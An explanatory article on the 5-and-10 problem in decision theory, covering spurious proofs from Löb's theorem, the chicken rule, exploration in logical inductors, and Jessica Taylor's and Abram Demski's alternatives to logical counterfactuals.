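# Researchers who reject logical counterfactuals as the way to solve the 5-and-10 problem

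## The 5-and-10 problem and why it led to logical counterfactuals

The 5-and-10 problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. An agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It cares only about money, and it can read and reason about its own program. It should take the $10, but some natural designs take the $5 because the agent validly proves that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. The March 2012 post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that such proofs are a problem for agents that decide by logic. The puzzle has since become the standard small example of a larger question about what it means to ask what would happen if a fixed program did something that it does not do.

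Many of the people who took up that question, including a good number at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for a theory of "logical counterfactuals", which are hypothetical worlds where a fixed computation returns an output other than its actual one. Others, chiefly Jessica Taylor and Abram Demski, came to think this search was misdirected.

Every decision theory has to compare what would follow from each available action. Of the two standard theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the action whose expected result is best given that one takes it, and causal decision theory (CDT) takes the action that would bring about the best result. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that both have problems when the agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic world. EDT needs the probability of each result conditional on each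 action. If an agent knows it will not take some action, it gives that action probability zero, and the conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero.

CDT is usually formalised with a causal graph, in which the agent's action is disconnected from its causes and set directly. This also removes connections that are logical rather than causal. Suppose two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A program using CDT assumes that its twin cooperates with some fixed probability p, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. Its twin is the same program, so it defects too, and each gets 1.

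### How the agent comes to take the $5

An agent that reasons by formal proof can take into account that its twin must act as it does. Slepnev (2011) described one such agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent has the full text of its own program and of the program that computes its surroundings. For each action, it looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get this much", then takes the action with the highest proved amount. The "if" is the material conditional of textbook logic, where "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false.

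In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant reduce the 5-and-10 problem to two short programs. The universe program pays out the value of whichever bill the agent takes. The agent program spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of a sentence where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time, the agent does find such a proof, although a person reading the two programs would expect the search to fail.

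The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. He showed that if a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if S is provable, then S", then it also proves S. The system can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S" only for sentences that it can prove anyway, rather than for every sentence as a general assurance that its proofs are correct.

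Let S be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5; and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose the system proves S.
2. The agent's search then turns up a proof on which the $5 pays more than the $10, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, which makes "if I take 5, I get 5" true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so "if I take 10, I get 0" has a false "if" part, and it is true as well.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. This reasoning uses nothing beyond the text of the two programs, and the system can carry it out for itself. It therefore proves "if S is provable, then S".
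6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The sentence S that the system proved is true, because the agent does take the $5. The problem is that the agent treats "if I take 10, I get 0" as information about the $10, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a low valuation a spurious counterfactual. Further thought does not correct it, since the agent's own behaviour keeps it true.

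In the discussion under *Decision Theory* (2018), the web version of that part of *Embedded Agency*, a reader asked Demski why the same argument doesn't prove the reverse and send the agent to the $10. Demski answered that the asymmetry comes from the agent's code, which checks for a proof in favour of the $5 first. A more even-handed agent could act on whichever proof it found first, but it would still have to search in some order, and people who build theorem provers seldom consider that the order might affect which theorems are true. Looking for short proofs first does help in the simplest case, because the straightforward proof that the $10 pays $10 is very short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that this can fail if a long computation is added to the branch of the universe program that pays $10. The straightforward proof then gets longer, while the spurious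 proof doesn't depend on that branch and stays about the same length.

### The chicken rule

Slepnev's design contains a safeguard that Vladimir Nesov devised, usually called the chicken rule, after the phrase "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether the system proves that the agent will not take some action. If there is such a proof, the agent takes that action at once.

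With this rule, the Löb argument fails at its second line. The system can prove from the universe program that taking the $10 pays $10. If it also proved S, it would have proved that taking the $10 pays both $10 and nothing. Both can hold only if the agent does not take the $10, so the system would have proved that the agent does not take it, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take it. A proof of S therefore no longer leads to the $5, so the system cannot prove "if S is provable, then S", and Löb's theorem does not apply. Slepnev showed that as long as the system proves only truths, the amounts it assigns to actions in problems like this one are correct.

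The chicken rule has drawbacks. Slepnev gave his agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can settle whether any statement has a proof. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, complained that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that an agent able to edit its program might well delete the rule. His own theorem nonetheless makes the rule hard to avoid, at least for simple agents that test the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed and known order. Once such an agent can prove that it will not take an action, every conditional about that action becomes provable, and the agent records whichever payoff it tested first. Benson-Tilsen proved that the only ordering that guarantees the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, tests an infinite payoff or the highest possible one first. This ordering has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the agent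 proved that it would not take an action, that action would look unbeatable, the agent would take it, and the system would have proved a falsehood.

In another repair that Demski mentions, the agent looks for the proof with the highest payoff instead of acting on any proof that favours one bill. He adds that this repair fails in Troll Bridge, a later problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason.

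### Probabilities in place of proofs

Real agents are never quite certain what they will do, if only because hardware fails, but Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this uncertainty often doesn't solve the problem. First, an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can run the spurious proof within that 95 per cent. Second, uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities defined but does not make them sensible. Suppose an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably broken, and a broken agent can expect bad results. The agent may keep going left for that reason, without having learned anything about what is on the right.

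Garrabrant has a sharper example that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market of betting programs called traders. Traders that bet well get richer and gain more influence over prices. Garrabrant's agent faces the 5-and-10 problem repeatedly. Each time, it uses the market to estimate its payoff given that it takes the $5 and given that it takes the $10, and it takes the $5 if the first estimate is higher.

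Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. On a scale where $10 counts as 1, it places conditional bets that push the expected payoff of taking the $5 to about 0.5 and that of taking the $10 to about 0, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 was accurate, and the market cancels its absurd bet about the $10 because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader therefore loses nothing and does the same every round. No other trader has enough money to move the price, so the agent takes the $5 forever. Garrabrant's construction shows only that some logical inductor behaves this way, not that a typical one does, but that is enough to rule out any guarantee that the agent will learn to take the $10.

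The standard remedy is exploration, which means that the agent takes an action whenever the market's probability for it falls below some small number ε. The bets about the $10 are then settled, the rich trader loses its money, and the agent learns to take the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds. But an agent that tries everything will eventually do something it cannot undo, such as shutting itself off, which is Garrabrant's example in the discussion under *Decision Theory*.

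Exploration can also mislead the agent, because an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken reliably. In Garrabrant's example, the agent also receives a bonus of $100 times the probability that its own market assigned beforehand to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would collect nearly $105. But the bonus in each round is fixed before the agent chooses, so the exploring agent always finds that taking the $10 looks $5 better. It settles on the $10 and earns little more than $10 a round.

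### A world where the program does something else

The remedies so far try either to keep the agent from knowing what it will do or to make it take each available action occasionally. A theory of logical counterfactuals would let the agent know exactly what it will do and still reason sensibly about what would happen if it acted differently.

Taylor, who once worked at MIRI, explains logical counterfactuals with the example of a robot. The robot studies physics, discovers that it is a machine, and reads its own source code, which she calls "A". It believes it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. The robot wants to keep believing that it could have taken Y. If it could have, then there is a possible world, with the same physics and the same code, in which A outputs Y. But what A outputs on given observations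 is a mathematical fact, so a world in which A outputs Y is logically incoherent. Such a world is a logical counterfactual. Imagining that the sun went out is easier, because that involves no logical contradiction.

Some decision theories depend on such worlds. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) ask an agent weighing two actions to imagine changes only in what depends on the output of its decision procedure. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent would then imagine both copies cooperating or both defecting, and would cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfying account of how to do this imagining, but they regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The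 comparison is weaker than it looks, because the mathematicians do not know which of the two is the contradiction, whereas Taylor's robot has already run the program.

### Whether there is a real problem here

Some readers suspect that the puzzle is an artefact. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises a doubt about the step from "S is provable" to "the agent takes the $5". Even if a proof of S exists, the agent might first find a proof that the $5 pays nothing and the $10 pays $10, stop there, and take the $10. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that its system is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. An agent hard-wired to look only for S would avoid this difficulty, but it would then be no surprise that it takes the $5.

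The doubt is correct about some agents. Benson-Tilsen had already noted that the same kind of step is valid only when the agent knows enough about the order of its own search. But the doubt does not apply to the program in *Embedded Agency*. That program takes the $5 if it finds a proof in favour of doing so and otherwise takes the $10, so no rival proof can trigger a choice first. Demski told another reader that somebody had once seriously proposed something like this program, so it is not a mere contrivance.

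A commenter answered the doubt by arguing that the core of the puzzle is what the agent could be thinking in the world where it takes the $5. On this view, the question is a test for decision procedures and doesn't depend on any particular formalism or algorithm. Garrabrant's rich trader example supports the commenter, because the agent takes the $5 round after round without any use of Löb's theorem. For the same reason, changing the logic would not be enough. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that give up some of the standard assumptions behind Löb's theorem. That may block the proof of S, but it doesn't help with the trader example, where the bet is never settled.

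Demski and Garrabrant consider a different suspicion, that the puzzle comes from how people set it up. An outside observer can see that the $10 is better because the observer has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, and can imagine other agents in the agent's place. The agent has no such view of itself. A designer could build this division in by hand and have the agent work out how much any program that took the $10 would receive. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct answers in his simple setting, but he sets it aside because he wants to understand agents that can discover for themselves where else their own program is running, as in the case of the twin.

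Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no "correct" counterfactuals and that agents may just invent them. They think the problem would remain, since intelligent agents evidently do something when they decide, and nobody can yet write down what it is. If a person about to take the $10 is asked what would happen if she took the $5, she may give an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind. This does her no harm, because she takes the $10 anyway. But a formal agent can take the $5, know that it takes the $5, and have an absurd belief about the $10 that stops it from noticing the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant present this as a gap in the theory that appears even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum, not as a prediction that future machines will make this mistake.

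### An attempt at a theory, and Taylor's objections

Garrabrant made one attempt to fill the gap at a MIRI workshop on decision theory, conjecturing that if the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than any proof of "if φ then not ψ", then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. One might hope that real connections between an action and its result are easier to prove than spurious ones. Garrabrant left "legitimate", "much shorter" and the choice of proof system informal. Most participants thought the conjecture had to be wrong, but they failed to find a counterexample and started calling it the "Trolljecture".

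*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* soon supplied a counterexample. An agent chooses between action 1, which pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2, which pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "if I take action 1, I get 10", and otherwise takes action 2. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves "if I take action 1, I get 0", and does not prove "if I take action 1, I get 10".

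The proof, carried out inside arithmetic, starts by supposing that the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0. Arithmetic must then be consistent, or the payoff would have been 0. Since the agent took action 1, its search must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10. Arithmetic can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1. Since arithmetic is consistent, it cannot also prove that action 1 pays 0, so the supposition is consistent with arithmetic. Arithmetic together with the supposition thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. The supposition is therefore refutable, and "if I take action 1, I get 0" is a theorem.

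The conjecture implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received nothing and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. The post attributes the failure to reasoning backward from the action to the proof search that led to it. This inference is logically valid, but a counterfactual is supposed to go forward from the action to its results. Causal graphs prevent backward inference by cutting the action off from its causes, but nobody had found a good equivalent for logic. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* presented a revived version of the conjecture, and the same person found a counterexample to that version too.

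Taylor's first objection to logical counterfactuals is that nobody has given a good account of them, as the fate of the conjecture illustrates. This objection would be weak on its own, because many useful notions went a long time without a good account, and somebody may yet supply one. Her second objection is that in a sense no account could succeed, since one can reason only so far about an incoherent world before reaching a contradiction. In the world where A outputs Y, the robot still has A's code and can run it step by step to get X. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including every possible payoff for Y, so the supposed world gives no guidance. A defender would have to say which calculations the robot must not finish while it imagines that world, and why those. Taylor accepts that such objections are not a full refutation, which would also have to answer the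 robot's question about Y in some other way.

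## Taylor's first alternative: no fact about what would have happened

Taylor's first answer to the robot is that there is no fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y, a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism. It grew out of "subjective implication decision theory", which she had published earlier in 2020. That theory is the easiest way to see how an agent might compare two actions without imagining an impossible world.

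The theory describes everything from the agent's own point of view. The agent makes observations, takes actions, and holds beliefs that it could in principle find to be false. "If I take the $10, I get $10" is such a belief, because the agent can test it by taking the $10. The agent also believes that it runs on a particular computer, C. Taylor means by this that C's observations and actions match the agent's own, whatever the agent decides to do, not that the agent is identical to C's program or to any other computation.

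In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent can then reason as follows.

1. If I choose the $10, C selects the $10, because I run on C.
2. If C selects the $10, I will soon be holding the $10 bill, because C controls which bill gets picked up.
3. If I hold the $10 bill, I get $10.
4. So if I choose the $10, I get $10.

The same steps show that choosing the $5 gets $5, so the agent takes the $10.

None of these steps alters a logical fact. The match between the agent and C holds for every choice, so the agent never has to suppose that C's program returns something it does not return. The agent only has to leave the program's output open, which it can do because it doesn't yet know the output. Taylor objects to theories that do alter logical facts because nothing in logic corresponds to intervening to change a result.

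The twin Prisoner's Dilemma works out the same way. In Taylor's version, the agent gets 10 if its twin cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. The twin runs on a second computer with the same starting state and workings as C, so the agent concludes that if it cooperates, both computers cooperate. It compares 10 for cooperating with 1 for defecting and cooperates, whereas an agent using CDT would defect.

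So the agent can reach the right conditionals, but it may also reach others. Taylor argues that the agent cannot learn its action early by simulating C, because by the time the simulation reaches the moment of choice, that moment has passed. But a proof can be much quicker than a simulation, and the Löb argument doesn't involve running the program. Taylor later conceded the point in a note added to her post. Her theory is very similar to earlier proof-searching agents, so by default it has spurious counterfactuals and needs something like the chicken rule to avoid them.

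### Possible only until the agent decides

Counterfactual nonrealism extends this way of deciding into a general view about what "could have" means. On this view, there is only the sequence of actions the agent takes and the sequence of observations it gets. Before the agent decides, several actions are possible only in the sense that it does not know which one it will take. Some of those possibilities may be logically inconsistent, but the agent cannot tell which until it decides. It can still use material conditionals to work out what would necessarily follow from each action, and take the action with the best guaranteed result.

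The robot's puzzle then goes away. Y was possible as far as the robot knew when it chose, but not after it had simulated its code. The two beliefs belong to different states of knowledge, so the robot can reconcile them without a world in which its code outputs Y.

Taylor names two drawbacks. One is that agents who know different things have trouble judging each other's choices. Suppose an observer has worked out that an agent's program takes the $5. For this observer, every material conditional that begins "if the agent takes the $10" is true, including the one that ends "it gets nothing", so the observer has no way to say that the agent chose badly. The observer's extra knowledge is what makes these conditionals useless, so it doesn't help to reply, as one reader did to Taylor, that this isn't a serious form of relativism because whoever knows more is simply more right.

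### Counterfactual mugging

The other drawback is that an agent's plans change over time in ways it would have wanted to prevent. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after heads.

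Taylor has to adjust the problem before her agent can reason about it. The coin never lands both heads and tails, so no observation could test a claim linking what the agent does after heads to what the predictor does after tails. She therefore has the predictor make its prediction before the flip and keep it secret.

Suppose the agent sees heads. It believes it will lose $10 if it pays and nothing if it refuses, so it refuses. Now suppose it can decide before the flip. Deciding to pay gives it a half chance of $1,000,000 and a half chance of losing $10, which is worth $499,995 on average. Deciding to refuse gives it nothing either way. So before the flip the agent wants to be one that pays, but it refuses once it sees heads.

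Nonrealism leads to this result because its conditionals depend on what the agent knows at the time, including everything it has seen. An updateless agent would pay, because it picks a policy for all possible observations as if the coin had not yet been flipped. Taylor suggested that a nonrealist agent might also pay if we gave up the assumption that an agent is a single self with one continuous lifetime, but she did not develop the idea. Ordinary EDT and CDT agents also refuse once they have seen heads, but the refusal still helped persuade Taylor for a time to prefer her second alternative, in which a different policy means a different program.

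### The happy dance problem

Demski objected that the material conditional is the wrong thing for a nonrealist to suppose. His example comes from *The Happy Dance Problem*, which credits its ideas mainly to Garrabrant. An agent may receive some money, and if it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. Getting the money is worth $1,000 to the agent without the dance and $900 with it. Beforehand, the agent assigns probability 0.5 to getting no money, 0.4 to getting the money and dancing, and 0.1 to getting the money and not dancing.

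The dance has no effect on whether the money arrives, so the agent should plan not to dance. Suppose it compares the two plans by conditioning on material conditionals. "If I get the money, I dance" rules out only the case where it gets the money and doesn't dance. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.9, so the chance of money is now 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and the expected value is $400. "If I get the money, I don't dance" rules out only the case where it gets the money and dances. The chance of money is then 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and the expected value is about $167, so the agent plans to dance.

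The error arises because both conditionals are true in every case without money, so supposing either plan rules out only cases with money. Since the agent expects to dance, supposing the plan not to dance rules out more of those cases and makes the money seem less likely.

One repair leaves the chance of money unchanged and changes only the probability of dancing given the money. Dancing then yields $450 and not dancing yields $500, which is the right order. But if a predictor tends to bring the money to agents who would dance on seeing it, the agent should plan to dance, and the repair still favors not dancing. The agent's probabilities could be the same with or without the predictor, so they aren't enough to determine which plan is better. *The Happy Dance Problem* adds facts about what the agent's code would do on inputs it never receives. These facts distinguish the two cases because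 they are correlated with the money only when a predictor is checking them. However, a nonrealist would find them hard to accept. As Demski put it to Taylor, treating an action as a function of observations is already close to believing in counterfactuals.

Taylor replied that by the time the agent considers dancing, it has seen the money and should have updated on it. The agent then compares $900 with $1,000 and does not dance. Demski agreed that this avoids the problem, which arises only for an agent that chooses its policy in advance, but he still took the example as a sign that the material conditional is the wrong tool. Taylor's reply works, but it commits the nonrealist to acting on what has been observed, and such an agent would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and to dance for the predictor.

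A reader asked how an agent that would never choose to dance could give dancing a probability of 0.4, and Demski accepted that this was a serious issue with the example. He then pointed out that an agent with accurate beliefs about itself can make a worse mistake. If it is almost certain that it dances whenever it gets the money, the plan not to dance seems to guarantee that it gets no money. So the agent dances, and its belief about itself was correct. This is a probabilistic version of the spurious counterfactual in the 5-and-10 problem.

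### Decisions in linear logic

Taylor later gave nonrealism a more exact form with linear logic, in which using a premise normally uses it up. In ordinary logic, someone who has "I have $1" and "$1 buys a candy bar" can conclude that they have a candy bar and still have the dollar. In linear logic the dollar is gone. Taylor was drawn to this because real choices are also irreversible. She writes the 5-and-10 problem as two rules, where ⊗ means having both things together:

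- TakeFive: Start → End ⊗ $5
- TakeTen: Start → End ⊗ $10

The agent looks for a proof that leads from Start to End with as much money as possible. Each proof is also a plan, so a proof that uses TakeTen is a plan to take the $10. The agent has only one Start, and either rule uses it up, so no single proof can show both what happens if the agent takes the $5 and what happens if it takes the $10. In this sense, there are no counterfactuals. But the agent can build either proof, which gives a definite meaning to the claim that it could take either bill.

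To bring in the agent's program, M, Taylor has each action also produce a token recording that the agent took it. Further rules turn the token for the $5 into the fact that M returns "Five", and the token for the $10 into the fact that M returns "Ten". The agent can use these rules only after it has acted. It knows that M's output will match its action, but it can't use the rules to work out that output in advance. This approach would fail if M had to return an answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run M for that long and learn its output before acting.

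The spurious proof can still arise in another way. Suppose the agent becomes sure that M returns "Five". If it then considers a plan to take the $10, it can derive that M returns "Ten", which contradicts its belief. From this contradiction it can prove anything, including that it gets $1,000,000. An agent that looks for the highest provable payoff will follow this plan and take the $10, so its belief that M returns "Five" must have been false. A more pessimistic agent might notice that the same contradiction also proves the worst possible payoff. It would then take the $5 and make its belief true. The first agent is protected because it searches for high payoffs first. Taylor says that her solution is essentially the one Benson-Tilsen had already given.

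Other people had hoped that using each premise only once would itself block self-referential reasoning, but Taylor treats the program's output as an ordinary fact that the agent can reuse. A commenter asked what linear logic added in that case. Taylor answered that her model needs no infinite search for proofs, handles decisions with several steps more neatly, and works even if the agent does not know its own code. It also derives the use of conditionals from simpler assumptions instead of taking it as given.

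The exercise made her less worried about how agents could judge each other and more worried about her second alternative. She moved back towards nonrealism, though without being confident in it. In the model, an observer can say that the $10 was available, because the rule TakeTen was there to use. But an observer who adds the fact that M returned "Five" runs into the same contradiction as the agent, and has to set that fact aside to say anything useful about the $10.

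### Leaving out what the agent thinks impossible

Two newer approaches also start from an agent's beliefs about its own acts, though neither uses Taylor's conditionals. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025), the more abstract of the two, compares two mathematical frameworks for describing what an agent believes and wants. In Leonard Savage's framework, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, and the agent must rank every such function, including absurd ones such as an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The agent also has no probabilities for its own acts, which are not part of the world it has beliefs about.

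Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker instead put everything into one collection of propositions, which includes both "I will take the $10" and "it will rain". Each proposition has a probability and a desirability, which is roughly the average value of the ways it could come true. Herrmann and colleagues favour this framework partly because it leaves out whatever the agent considers impossible, a property they call austerity.

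Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can sensibly have probabilities for its own acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued in 1991 that they have no sensible interpretation, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that they are meaningful and that deliberation often requires them. An agent without these probabilities could never assign its own act a probability of zero. But if the agent can read its own program, lacking them would not stop it from proving what it will do.

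If an agent in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework is certain that it won't take the $10, then "I take the $10" is not among its propositions, so its value is undefined. In the discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one of the authors called the loss of such counterfactuals "a feature, not a bug". In the author's example, a person makes a series of similar choices between two rooms, one holding $100 and the other nothing, and learns after each choice what was in both. "I should have entered room B" can then be a way of learning which room to enter next time, rather than a claim about what would have happened.

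This removes the false belief that the $10 pays nothing, but it doesn't get the agent the $10. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 now has only that option, so it takes it. Treating regret as a lesson for the future works in the example because the person sees inside both rooms. But in Garrabrant's market, the bets about the $10 are never settled, so there is no lesson to learn. Another commenter worried that in problems like counterfactual mugging, an austere agent would do badly the first time and only then learn to change how it decides.

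### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take the opposite course and require that the agent never become certain. Their agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each describing both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings, and it updates these beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on taking it, which shifts probability towards universes where it does so. They describe the agent as acting as if its choice decided which universe it lives in, and explicitly offer this as a replacement for logical counterfactuals. As in Taylor's account, several actions are open because the agent is uncertain about itself.

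To keep these conditional probabilities defined, they assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible history of actions and observations has positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random ensures this. The agent can therefore be nearly, but never entirely, sure that it won't take the $10.

This is an improvement in the plain 5-and-10 problem. If taking the $10 pays $10 in every universe the agent considers, the agent expects $10 from taking it, however unlikely it thinks it is to do so. The agent that searched for proofs also knew the payoffs, but went wrong because it could prove what it would do.

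The improvement depends on the agent being completely certain of the payoffs. Suppose it assigns 99 per cent probability to universes where it takes the $5 and gets $5, 0.1 per cent to universes where it takes the $10 and gets $10, and 0.9 per cent to universes where it takes the $10 and gets nothing. Given that it takes the $10, it expects only $1, so it takes the $5. It therefore never sees what the $10 pays, so nothing corrects the estimate. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response. With those beliefs, the agent treats any departure from the policy as strong evidence that it is in a bad universe. They call such beliefs dogmatic, and think their agents may be more prone to them than ordinary agents, which do not treat their own actions as evidence about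 the world. The remedy they discuss is again exploration, which they warn could leave the agent permanently disabled.

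## Proposals that change the policy or the program

Taylor's second alternative, policy-dependent source code, accepts that there is a fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Taylor argues that the robot would then have had a different program, and would have seen that program when it read its own code.

The argument distinguishes a policy, which maps everything an agent might observe to the action it would then take, from a program, which is one way of carrying out a policy. Each program carries out only one policy, because what it returns on given observations is a mathematical fact. The robot read that its program was A and then took X. If it asks what would have happened had it read "A" and taken Y, it is asking about a policy that A does not carry out. With that policy, its program would have been a different one, say B, and it would have read "B". The incoherent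 world appeared only because the robot imagined a different action while keeping the observation that its code was A.

Oddly, this means that to know what an agent would have done, one needs its whole policy and not just the part about its actual program. Suppose program A takes the $5, and consider the policy "take the $10 on reading A, and the $5 on reading anything else". A does not carry out this policy, because A takes the $5 on reading A. An agent with the policy must therefore have a different program, so it reads that program and takes the $5.

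Taylor has to give up the common assumption that what an agent sees at any time depends only on what it did earlier. She calls this assumption linear interactive causality. Under her proposal, what the robot reads in its code depends on its whole policy, including what it would do after reading it. Taylor accepts that this makes problems harder to analyse. She thinks the assumption may still hold in simpler settings, but not where an agent learns its own code.

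In return, she avoids both drawbacks of nonrealism. An observer who knows that a program took the $5 can still say that a different policy would have earned $10, and an agent that compares whole policies pays the mugger in counterfactual mugging.

### The 5-and-10 problem without the chicken rule

Taylor thinks that an agent who reasons this way does not need the chicken rule. The spurious proof shows that program A takes the $5, which makes "if I take the $10, I get nothing" true. An agent that accepts policy-dependent source code can agree with both claims, but to value the $10, it considers a case in which its program is not A. What A returns is irrelevant to that case, so knowing its action in advance does the agent no harm.

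The agent still needs to know what the other program would earn. Taylor assumes that the agent has a model of the world that predicts the observations each policy would lead to. With a good model, the agent takes the $10, but if every program that takes the $10 gets nothing in the model, the agent takes the $5 and never sees anything to correct the model, as in Garrabrant's market. Taylor answers that learning a good model is a problem for every approach. That is fair, but her proposal then relies on counterfactuals that are already in the model and doesn't explain how they got there.

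A commenter objected that many programs take the $10, and nothing determines which of them the agent would have had. Taylor agreed that this remains a theoretical problem, but said that the choice of program makes no difference in most decision problems, and that in others one can assume a family of programs.

### Demski's objection

Demski asked why this was any better than keeping the program fixed and imagining that it ran differently. He suspected that the contradiction had only moved back a step, because program B would conflict with the facts about how the programmers wrote A. Taylor replied that those facts would be different too. If the robot reads B, it should expect to learn that the programmers wrote B, and that something earlier led them to do so. The changes go back until they reach something like a random event, the initial conditions of the universe or the laws of physics.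 None of this is logically impossible, so the robot won't reach a contradiction however long it reasons.

Demski also asked what the agent is supposed to know when it chooses a policy. If it ignores even its mathematical knowledge, it has no reliable beliefs about which programs produce which behaviour. Taylor's agent ignores only its observations and keeps what it has proved. Demski thought this agent would face the usual trouble with spurious proofs, the objection Taylor answered by pointing out that the proofs are about A.

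His main worry was that the imagined worlds could be very unlike the real one. Suppose an agent has played the 5-and-10 game many times, and going left has always paid 10, while going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, the agent must imagine a program with the same history that goes right anyway. If such programs mostly exist in worlds where this game is extremely rare and going right would probably pay 100, the agent would go right.

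Taylor also questioned logical counterfactuals, because they require the agent to imagine that a program that only maximizes its payoff picks the worse option. She thinks that if an agent goes right, it is more reasonable to conclude that it was never a pure optimizer. An agent that intends to go right on the hundredth turn should expect to find, when it reads its code, that it is not a pure optimizer.

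Demski felt that Taylor had missed the problem, and he gave a more exact version. It uses a series of programs with built-in exceptions. The Nth program goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right at most 1/N of the time. The worlds that produce these programs vary greatly, and in this example 10 per cent of them are much richer than the real world could be. By around N = 10, one of the programs is likely to be in a rich world. That program would go right after having gone right only a tenth of the time, so when the agent reaches the same point, going right looks like a way of being the lucky program. The agent goes right until its share is above a tenth again. As a result, it never learns to go left more than about 90 per cent of the time, and it averages about 9.5 a turn when it could have 10. Demski added that this outcome was far from obvious, and that he was being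 loose about how such an agent might reason.

This reverses the mistake in the cosmic ray example, where the agent avoided going right because only a damaged agent would do so. Both agents treat their choice as evidence of what kind of agent they are, and give that evidence more weight than what they know about the payoffs.

In reply, Taylor distinguished the payoff an agent thinks it is maximizing from the one, if any, that its behaviour maximizes. An agent that goes right on the tenth turn may be maximizing something else, or nothing. Either is easier to imagine than a world where going right maximizes the payoff the agent has in mind, which is what a logical counterfactual requires. She granted that these worlds might still be strange in a troublesome way, since each odd exception is further evidence that an unusual process produced the agent. She compared this to the smoking lesion problem,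 in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and an agent must decide whether to avoid smoking because it is a sign of the lesion. She expected her proposal to have a lot in common with EDT.

Demski found the idea more plausible after this, but still expected it to fail for the reason he had given. Taylor's comparison counts against logical counterfactuals, but it doesn't answer Demski's objection, because a world can be coherent and still be a bad guide to what the agent would get by going right. Taylor said that the theory was not well worked out. She thought its advantage was that logical incoherence did not prevent people from working it out. She has since written that it works less well than she had thought.

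### Smaller and larger edits

One way to keep the imagined world close to the real one is to change the program as little as possible. The commenter Darmani suggested that in the world where the robot takes Y, its code is A′, which is the same as A except that it returns Y in this situation. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. Pearl pairs a model of the actual world with a twin that has the same background conditions, changes one thing in the twin, and works out what follows. Darmani and colleagues had built a programming language for such questions. It can estimate, for example, the chance that a drug that failed at one dose would have worked at twice the dose. Taylor accepted A′ as a version of her own proposal.

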